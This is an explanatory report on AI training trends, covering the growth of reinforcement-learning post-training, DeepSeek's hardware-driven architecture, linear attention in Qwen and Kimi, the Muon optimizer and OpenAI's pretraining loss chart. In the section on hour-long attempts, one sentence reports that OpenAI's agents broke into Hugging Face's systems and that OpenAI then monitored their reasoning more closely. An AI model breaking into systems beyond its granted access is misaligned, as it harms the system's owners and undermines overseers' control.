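| Olmo 3, 2025 | about 9 days | 44.5 days | 20% by time |

The figure of 5,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3's post-training comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which puts the whole training run at 2.788 million. The 5,000 hours are misleadingly low because DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from answers by R1-series models, and the figure evidently doesn't include training those models. The R1 figure, which comes to $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, covers R1-Zero, the creation of training examples and R1 itself, but not the earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips.

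Olmo 3's 20% is also approximate, because the number of chips varied during post-training. Pretraining still used most of the GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues say they repeated post-training runs because they lacked theory on how to choose the settings, especially for reinforcement learning. Testing each version also took a larger share of compute than in pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers to test questions.

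The available numbers for frontier companies are weaker. Lambert's talk includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI use their combined compute. Post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of the total in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. Lambert's heading for the estimate says post-training "now takes most of a frontier lab's compute", but neither company published the figures, and those for the later quarters are projections.

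The estimate leaves 38% of compute at the end of 2026 for serving users and everything else. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, serving takes about 30 to 50%. If serving took 50%, post-training could not take 55%. The result also depends on how post-training is defined, since reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which an outsider could easily confuse with serving.

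Even with pretraining's share down to 7%, the two companies would be using more compute for it in late 2026 than in early 2024 if their total compute grew more than 9.6-fold over that period.

A data supplier has reported a similar shift. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Chetan Rane, an executive at Scale AI, whose customers include Google DeepMind and Meta. Rane said that more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells these services, and its claim covers only its own orders, not how laboratories used their chips.

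### Attempts that last an hour

In 2022, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning environment was simple. It presented one prompt, and the attempt ended when the model gave one answer. Training a model to use a bank's website requires a working imitation of the site that includes nearly every step a customer might take, and a way to check whether the task succeeded. Scale AI builds such imitations, according to Kantrowitz.

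The copies are necessary because a developer can't send thousands of agents to practise on a real online shop. The Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a training task needs a checkable result and must be repeatable thousands of times from the same starting point. Coding tasks meet the second condition because each attempt can have its own copy of the same files. Cloning applications such as Gmail and Slack still takes a lot of manual work, which may be one reason why models learned to program faster than they learned to use a computer.

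The attempts have also become longer. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported little progress in software engineering because testing such work took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on one benchmark, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. By 2026 developers had accepted the delay, as Lambert shows with a chart from Microsoft AI. In one day of a production run, the median attempt took 7 minutes for a mathematics or science problem, 51 minutes for web research, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

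The chart covers a million attempts from that day. If the average attempt lasted an hour, about 42,000 were in progress at any moment. R1-Zero produced about 650,000 answers a day on 512 GPUs, but each was a single uninterrupted text. The newer system has to run tens of thousands of simulated computers in addition to the model.

Lambert mentions several other demands on computing resources. Longer attempts need more memory to store earlier tokens. Where no program can check the result, another language model has to grade it. OpenAI also began to monitor its models' reasoning more closely after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the monitored models use.

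Post-training recipes have also multiplied, and according to Lambert they changed more in the last year than in the previous three. In one newer approach, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a developer trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics or coding. A single final model then generates its own answers and learns from the specialist models' assessments of them. Xiaomi introduced the approach with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it.

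Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for outsiders, as pretraining did around the beginning of 2023. He thinks money and commitment could solve this. He has an interest in such funding because he heads Trillium Labs, a non-profit that does post-training research. But the length of the attempts supports his point. A university could have afforded R1's $294,000 of computation, starting from DeepSeek's free base model, but it would struggle to build and run thousands of simulated workplaces. Lambert also thinks published research badly neglects several subjects, including open environments and scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

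### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Some researchers object that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If they are right, much of the credit for R1 belongs to the people who built and pretrained DeepSeek-V3.

Guo and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for this view. They conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

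The mathematics of GRPO supports the same conclusion. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that contains no correct answer. If it solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, that chance falls to 1.6%, and most of the computation is wasted. A reward of 0 or 1 also can't give the model a fact it has never seen. R1 scored 41 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on AIME but only five points higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

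However, a problem the model could not solve at the start may become solvable once it has improved on easier ones, and it can then learn from that problem too. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

An improvement in reliability alone can also look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in more than a third of attempts. Only the second model is useful for the task, although the first can also do every step.

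R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities or made it use existing ones more reliably. A better test would give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If R1-Zero still solved problems that the base model never did, the training would have added new abilities; otherwise, it would mainly have made success more frequent.

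Researchers also disagree about how far the skills generalise beyond the training tasks. Rane told Kantrowitz there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, who had earlier credited most progress to data, said reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He thought it possible but unlikely that models would excel only at what developers had put into a benchmark or training environment.

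Dwarkesh Podcast presents a more doubtful view. Nobody can replay an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times, so skills learned from office tasks would have to carry over to such work without practice. These views are informed opinions rather than measurements, but the question affects how laboratories divide their staff. If skills spread widely, a limited set of good environments may be enough. Otherwise, each new kind of work will need its own environments and graders, and more people to build them.

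## DeepSeek-V3 and its successors: architecture designed around hardware cost

DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, is the best counterexample to the claim that architecture research faded. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, five months after Llama 3. For Llama 3, Meta had kept an ordinary dense network and worked on data and scale. DeepSeek, which had 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs to Meta's 16,384 H100s, redesigned the network so that each token needed less arithmetic and less memory. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, slightly above the largest Llama 3 model's 87.3%, with about a tenth of the training compute.

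### Choosing 8 experts out of 256

Most of a Transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward steps. In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single feed-forward step with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One of them processes every token. A router chooses 8 of the other 256 for each token:

1. Each expert i has a learned vector e_i. The router takes the dot product of e_i with the token's vector and converts it to a score s_i between 0 and 1.
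2. It selects the eight experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where b_i is a correction for uneven use.
3. It divides each selected s_i by the sum of all eight, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's training compute as 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3 model.

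The correction b_i helps spread work evenly across GPUs. The experts sit on different GPUs, so if the router keeps choosing the same few, their GPUs fall behind while the others wait. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relies mainly on b_i instead. After each training step, it lowers b_i by 0.001 for an overloaded expert and raises it by 0.001 for an underused one. The correction affects which experts the router selects but not the weights of their outputs.

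Another routing rule limits each token to experts in at most four servers, because GPUs exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second within a server but at only 50 between servers.

### Shrinking the attention cache

To write the next token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Serving software keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek-V3 runs 128 attention computations in each layer, and in an ordinary design each would have a key and a value of 128 numbers. For every token, each layer would have to store

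2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers. The cache holds these and 64 more that carry the token's position. Other learned matrices can reconstruct the keys and values for all 128 computations from the 512 numbers. Each layer now stores 576 numbers per token, or 1/57 as many. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the total is

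576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token,

which matches the figure that Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek give. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache sizes are:

| Model | Kilobytes per token | Gigabytes for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's dimensions with ordinary attention | 3,998 | 512 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 516 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 328 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 9 |

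With ordinary attention, one user's long document would fill the memory of more than six H100s. Llama 3 reduces that to one by sharing keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 compresses them instead, a method DeepSeek had already used in DeepSeek-V2. Compression could lose information that the model needs, but DeepSeek reports performance comparable to ordinary attention.

### Eight-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication

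DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so if one number in a matrix is far larger than the rest, scaling the whole matrix to fit it rounds many of the others to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers passing between layers in groups of 128 and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128, so that an extreme value affects only the numbers scaled with it. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with too little precision. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%, so DeepSeek's software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

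To test the effect of 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit arithmetic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the losses stayed within 0.25% of each other, which DeepSeek considers well within the random variation of training.

Communication was the other difficulty. Every mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and bring the results back. In DeepSeek-V3 this took about as long as the computation, so a GPU that waited for it would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, pairs a batch going forward through the layers with one going backward, so the GPU can compute on one while the other's data is in transit.

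By the 6ND formula, with N as the active parameters, each of DeepSeek's GPUs performed about 340 trillion useful operations a second in pretraining. Meta's GPUs each performed 400 trillion with 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek got less useful work out of each chip than Meta did, but its engineering kept the mixture of experts from slowing the chips down much, so a tenfold saving in operations became a tenfold saving in GPU-hours.

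Communication also limits how fast the model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate the time for one exchange when each GPU handles 32 tokens, each of which goes to nine experts as a vector of about 7,000 numbers. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back:

3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 gigabytes per second = 121 microseconds.

With two such exchanges in each of 61 layers, a user can get at most 67 tokens a second. The 900-gigabyte-per-second connections in Nvidia's newer system would raise that limit to about 1,200. The formula for this limit includes the number of experts per token, which is an architecture choice.

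### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. According to the technical report, it excludes all earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it counts only GPU-hours, it also excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data, and it evidently excludes the cost of the R1-series models.

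The excluded experiments were large. One of them, the 8-bit test, addressed a single question about number formats. Its bigger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. If it was the same size, its two runs took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or four-fifths of the compute used to train GPT-3. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed, they would have cost around $400,000.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what share of its research compute spending went to the final run. If the share was the same as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's estimates, DeepSeek's total would have been about $25 million to $58 million.

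### DeepSeek V4's sparse attention

Latent attention shrinks the cache, but each new token still has to be compared with every earlier one. In DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, a small and cheap component called an indexer first scores the earlier tokens, and full attention then covers only those with the highest scores. This is sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, that alternates two kinds of attention layer:

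- Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, and an indexer picks 1,024 entries to use.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

Both kinds of layer also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. In a text of a million tokens, the sparse layers use 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and the heavily compressed layers use about 7,800. The indexer must score all 250,000, so computation still grows with length, though much more slowly.

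DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4 needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. These figures are calculations, not measurements of speed, and they don't show how the new attention affects answer quality. V4's higher scores don't show this either, because V4 also has a new optimizer and more than twice as much pretraining data as V3.

DeepSeek made another change in V4 to improve the model's abilities, although it adds 6.7% to the time of a pipeline stage. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole network. V4 has four such vectors, and every layer mixes them. With unrestricted mixing, signals can grow from layer to layer until training fails. DeepSeek prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal by requiring the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to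 add up to 1.

Even so, V4's loss repeatedly jumped during training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not stop this from recurring. DeepSeek found two remedies. One separates the router's updates from those of the rest of the network, and the other limits extreme values in the feed-forward step. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why they work. It also calls the design "relatively complex" because, to reduce risk, it kept many components it had already tested.

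### Linear attention in Qwen3-Next and Kimi

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear use linear attention in most of their layers. A linear attention layer has no growing list of keys and values. It keeps a matrix S of fixed size and updates it with each token, much as a recurrent network updates its summary:

S_new = S D + β (v − S D k) kᵀ.

Here k and v are the token's key and value, D makes old content fade, and β sets the strength of the update. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the matrix currently returns for that key. Suppose nothing fades, the key has length 1, the matrix returns 3 for it, the new value is 5 and β is 0.5. The layer adds half of the difference, so the matrix then returns 4.

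A matrix of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so both designs have one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. Only a quarter of the layers then need a cache that grows with the text. The two designs differ mainly in D. In Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3-Next uses, everything in a matrix fades at the same rate. In Kimi Delta Attention, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, each dimension of the key has its own rate, so a layer can discard some information and keep the rest.

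*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from a developer outside Moonshot, compares Gated DeltaNet directly with Kimi Delta Attention. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02. It also raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 5. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a similar difference in loss, 0.026, between Gopher and Chinchilla, though losses on different texts are only roughly comparable. The gain is respectable for one change inside a layer, but it doesn't show that either linear method matches full attention. Moonshot does claim, in *Kimi Linear*, that its design is the first of its kind to outperform full attention "under fair comparisons".

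Moonshot then built its largest model, Kimi K3, on this design. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and each token uses 104 billion of them and 16 of 896 experts. The earlier Kimi K2, from mid-2025, had 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and compressed attention like DeepSeek's, according to AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*. Kimi K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* cites a score of 57.1 for the model on an independent index of model ability, compared with 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 51.1 for the next open model.

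Moonshot's announcement, Kimi (2026), puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's, counting all the changes between the models, including better data. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, data improved by an average of about 1.5-fold a year. If Moonshot's data improved at that rate in the year between K2 and K3, then as a very rough estimate, the network and the training methods together contributed a factor of about 1.65.

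### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax went in the opposite direction. Its M1 model had seven linear attention layers for every full one, but M2 used full attention throughout. Yin (2026), in *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure*, summarises the explanation that the company's head of pretraining published:

- Linear attention did worse at long reasoning and at tasks with many steps, and the available tests were poor at detecting this.
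- In theory it needs less computation than full attention once a text exceeds a few thousand tokens. To get that saving in practice, MiniMax would have needed software that didn't exist yet, including ways to store the matrix at low precision and to reuse earlier work.

Reusing earlier computation has a large effect on price. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long program that an agent rereads at every step, and the server can save its results for that text. On Moonshot's own service, more than 90% of the input in coding work is repeated text. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for repeated text and $3.00 for new text, so the average price at a 90% reuse rate is $0.57. A design that can't reuse earlier computation would lose most of this saving, however efficient it is in theory. Moonshot had to write new software to make reuse work with K3's linear layers.

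MiniMax's engineering objection therefore looks temporary, and its team expects linear or sparse attention to become worthwhile once texts grow faster than GPU capacity. The objection about quality is more serious because it conflicts with Moonshot's claim. Both companies could be right, since they tested different linear methods and MiniMax's models had fewer full-attention layers than Moonshot's to compensate for the weaknesses of linear attention.

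Developers had not agreed on an answer by mid-2026:

| Model | Attention | Linear layers per full layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet and full | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Kimi Delta Attention and compressed | 3 |
| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | Lightning and compressed | 7 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (Tencent) | Mamba2 and full | about 8 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | compressed, with DeepSeek's sparse selection | none |
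| DeepSeek V4 | compressed, partly sparse | none |
| MiniMax M2.5 | full | none |

The K3 ratio comes from a summary of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3*, and the other rows from Yin.

### Muon

Developers also changed the optimizer. AdamW, which DeepSeek used for V3, adjusts each parameter separately, based on its own history. Muon, which Jordan and six co-authors introduced in 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. A proposed update to a matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon makes them all about equally strong, so the weak ones also contribute to learning.

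Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short calculation that needs only matrix multiplication. In DeepSeek's version, each of the first eight steps changes the strength x of a direction to

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

A weak direction of strength 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one step and to 0.99 after two. It then fluctuates around 1 until two final steps with different coefficients settle it at 1.

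DeepSeek used the Muon optimizer for most of V4 because the model learned faster and trained more stably with it. Moonshot used a variant for K3 that treats each attention computation separately. Muon also required extra engineering, because it has to process each matrix whole, whereas AdamW lets developers split a matrix among GPUs wherever they like. DeepSeek therefore had to develop a new way to distribute the parameters.

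DeepSeek has thus changed the architecture, the optimizer and the training objective, all of which Raffel's researchers could take as given in 2023. It changed the objective by training V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one.

### Architecture research or engineering?

This work could count as both architecture research in the old sense and engineering. Researchers propose a new layer, write down its equations and compare it with the old one, but most of the changes are meant to save money on particular chips and must be shown to work in large runs.

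Yin leans towards the engineering view. He argues that architecture now improves efficiency, while capability comes from training, and notes that models with linear, sparse and full attention are mixed together on the leaderboards. But those models also differ in data, size and post-training, so the rankings don't show the effect of attention alone. He concedes that efficiency affects capability, because the cost of attention determines how much reinforcement learning on long tasks a company can afford.

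If a cost motive were enough to make an architecture engineering rather than research, the Transformer would count as engineering too. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence largely because it made poor use of parallel chips, and they reported training compute alongside their translation scores.

It is better to count a change as architecture research only if it alters what the network computes. Eight-bit arithmetic leaves the results the same apart from rounding, and DualPipe only changes the order of the work, so both are engineering. V4's four mixed vectors and K3's Attention Residuals are architecture research because they change the computation itself.

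Mixture of experts and the new forms of attention are harder to classify, because they change the computation in order to save money. It would help to know whether each design outlasts the hardware problem that prompted it. For example, DeepSeek-V4 kept mixture of experts but dropped the limit on how many servers a token can reach. That limit had been a compromise to suit the network between servers, and the team removed it after finding another way to keep training efficient.

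The most informative evidence would be loss curves for the old and new designs at several sizes, trained on the same data, with compute measured in FLOP. A lead that appears in small models and grows with compute, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, would be an architectural advance in the old sense, while a saving that exists only in dollars on one kind of chip would be engineering. A similar test for Muon would train the same network on the same text with Muon and the older optimizer, each carefully tuned. If the saving holds across sizes, Muon is a general advance in training methods that a small group could have demonstrated, even though using it to train a trillion-parameter model takes a large engineering team.

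On the present evidence, I would count most of these changes as architecture research, though of a kind that fewer people can do. The gain from Kimi Delta Attention was measurable at 5 billion parameters, which is within reach of a well-funded university. But MiniMax's problems appeared only in long reasoning, and DeepSeek reports that stability is a significant challenge when training models with trillions of parameters. Architecture work at the frontier now depends on the same clusters and engineers as the rest of training, so it is hard to count separately in figures for staff or compute.

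### What open and closed laboratories publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Chinese companies that release open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't publish their architectures. Yin acknowledges that his argument rests partly on the assumption that closed models have conventional designs, which nobody outside those companies can check.

The public record could exaggerate the role of architecture. DeepSeek is short of chips, so it has more reason than most companies to redesign its network. Its reports also describe the layers in full but the training data in only a few paragraphs. And companies rarely publish failed designs, though MiniMax did publish an account of its reversal.

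Outsiders could equally underestimate architecture's contribution. If a closed laboratory has found a much better network and kept it secret, they will probably credit the gains to data or reinforcement learning, the methods they already know about.

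## OpenAI's pretraining record, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gave outsiders their first multi-year record of pretraining inside a closed laboratory. In it, Jakub Pachocki charted the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. He was arguing for shared limits on AI development, under which developers would not go below an agreed loss until they could monitor their models well enough. The chart shows when OpenAI's pretraining improved and when it stood still, but it has no details about network designs or training data.

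Every model was scored on the same text, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI now relies on it most. The company's staff already favoured this kind of test before 2026. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion of that model's training, they considered the internal codebase their best held-out test because it isn't public, and they joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

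### From 0.99 to 0.76

Pachocki's text gives three values. Microsoft soon added a fourth by running its MAI-2 Base on the same test with OpenAI's permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman as saying the result is in the same range as that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
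|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model behind its 2026 mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The last column is a geometric average, equal to e raised to minus the loss. The differences look small for a single token but multiply over a passage. For 100 tokens of code, the model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million times as high as GPT-4 does (e^(100 × 0.15)).

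Pachocki doesn't name the model with a loss of 0.76. It is probably GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest named model on the chart, but it could be the unreleased model after that. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

The loss did not fall steadily between these values. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.2 (December 2025) was hardly better than GPT-4 (March 2023). GPT-4.5 (February 2025) did about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI therefore had a clearly better base model in early 2025 but released models built on weaker ones for the rest of the year.

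The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the fall in loss at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one year at the second.

The factor of seven is large partly because the first slope is so close to zero. At a slope of 0.022 a year, it would take more than three and a half years to match GPT-4's improvement of 0.08 over GPT-3.5, so the later models added almost nothing to the trend. The fit also uses release dates, and a company can hold back a finished model or build several releases on one base model. The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year over the about three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76.

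### Why GPT-5 had a weaker base than GPT-4.5

According to the notes on GPT-4.5, OpenAI's staff used each whole number in a GPT name to mark a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a half number would mark about a tenfold increase. GPT-5 broke the pattern with a smaller training run, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

A smaller model suits reinforcement learning because a model half the size can generate about twice as many practice answers with the same compute. It is also cheaper to serve to users. GPT-5 was the stronger model in mathematics and programming despite its weaker base.

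The chart therefore shows the models OpenAI chose to release, which aren't always the best its pretraining staff could make. If GPT-5.2 matched GPT-4's loss with far less compute, pretraining had improved a lot, and OpenAI had used the improvement to make its models cheaper. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the plot that would settle this, with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one.

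OpenAI also kept spending on research during the flat years. Denain and Wu estimate that about $4.5 billion of the $5 billion it spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Some of that must have gone to pretraining research, whose results would appear in the chart only when OpenAI trained a new large base model. But the estimate doesn't separate pretraining experiments from reasoning experiments, so it can't show that OpenAI was preparing the improvement of 2026.

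### Where the gains of 2023 to 2025 came from

Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss is a good test of this because it leaves out both post-training and the benefit of reasoning before answering. If the gains came from later training, one would expect ability to rise while loss stayed flat.

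The models still became more capable. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous researcher, shows that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The researcher suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached the two companies at different times. The data for each company are sparse, but the timing for OpenAI supports Mowshowitz, since its models' index scores began rising faster during the years when their loss barely moved.

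His conclusion holds for the abilities of the released models. But OpenAI's pretraining research in those years may have achieved more than those abilities show, because cheaper base models may have made the reasoning work affordable.

Pachocki gives pretraining more credit. He thinks a model's abilities come from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. By his account, OpenAI went on to train reasoning models because GPT-4 could already use written-out reasoning productively. If so, the flat stretch would be the time it took to bring out what a base model at 0.91 could already do. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results are compatible with this, since its base model already solved some competition problems before reinforcement learning made it solve most of them.

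Pachocki could describe any improvement at constant loss as drawing out a hidden ability, so the chart can't disprove his view. OpenAI could test it by giving the same 2025 post-training to two base models, one with GPT-3.5's loss and one with GPT-4's. If he is right, the weaker model should gain much less. If the two end up with similar abilities, later training supplies more of the ability than he allows.

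In Pachocki's best example, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and the important results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. But a newer model usually has newer post-training too, which could also explain the results. Mowshowitz accepts the story but doubts that the lower loss caused the jump, because everything else about the models was improving at the same time. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki says this was not clear in advance.

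The capabilities index gives another reason for caution. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's trend on the index has been roughly straight since 2024. The sevenfold faster fall in loss in 2026 therefore did not bring a matching speedup on the index. If loss were the main driver of ability, OpenAI's models should have improved noticeably faster. But gains from post-training might have slowed just as pretraining picked up, or the index might measure the newest abilities poorly.

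### A small test set and a new tokenizer

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but considers it possible. He notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

A small test set adds random error, but probably not enough to produce the 2026 drop from 0.91 to 0.76. All the models predict the same tokens, so the error in comparing two models depends on how much the difference between them varies from token to token. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average difference over n independent tokens is 1/√n. For only 10,000 tokens that is 0.01, a fifteenth of the drop. Neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, so the real error is larger, but it would have to be many times larger to account for the drop.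 In the flat stretch, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models could easily be chance.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a more awkward problem. OpenAI used one called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and changed to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary, with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the same text contains. Suppose a piece of code has 300 tokens under the old tokenizer and 288 under the new one. GPT-4's total loss on it is

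300 × 0.91 = 273.

A model that predicts the code equally well but uses the new tokenizer has the same total spread over fewer tokens:

273 / 288 = 0.95.

A later model that scored 0.91 would then be better than GPT-4. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, and if the new tokens are longer on this code, the chart understates progress after 2023. That would slightly weaken Mowshowitz's reading, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens. Suleyman says that MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, and he proposes that laboratories report bits per byte. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

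The choice of text could distort the curve more than either of these. A company that puts more code into its training data will lower its loss on code, even if its model gets no better at predicting anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may bring future gains. Pachocki acknowledges a version of the problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training text makes code a poor guide to their general abilities. OpenAI also calls the snapshot its current main test, so it may contain newer programming libraries and styles that were missing from the older models' training data. Many research teams have worked to lower the loss on this snapshot, so some of their choices probably suit OpenAI's code better than text in general.

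Microsoft found that MAI-2 Base, a model from outside OpenAI, came close to GPT-5.6 Sol. This rules out the possibility that OpenAI's recent models did well only because OpenAI's code had leaked into their training data, since an outside model should then have lagged far behind. However, Microsoft measured this itself and is a close partner of OpenAI.

Anthropic has since published its own record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the loss of the company's base models has also fallen over time. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two companies' loss values are not directly comparable.

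Ord's suspicion is therefore most plausible for the exact shape of the curve, including how flat it was before 2026 and how sharply it bends. An artefact could account for most of the later fall only if the training mix had changed a lot or the tokenizer had changed a second time. Measuring the same models' loss per byte on ordinary prose would be a good check.

### What caused the fall in 2026

In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and, to a lesser degree, automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

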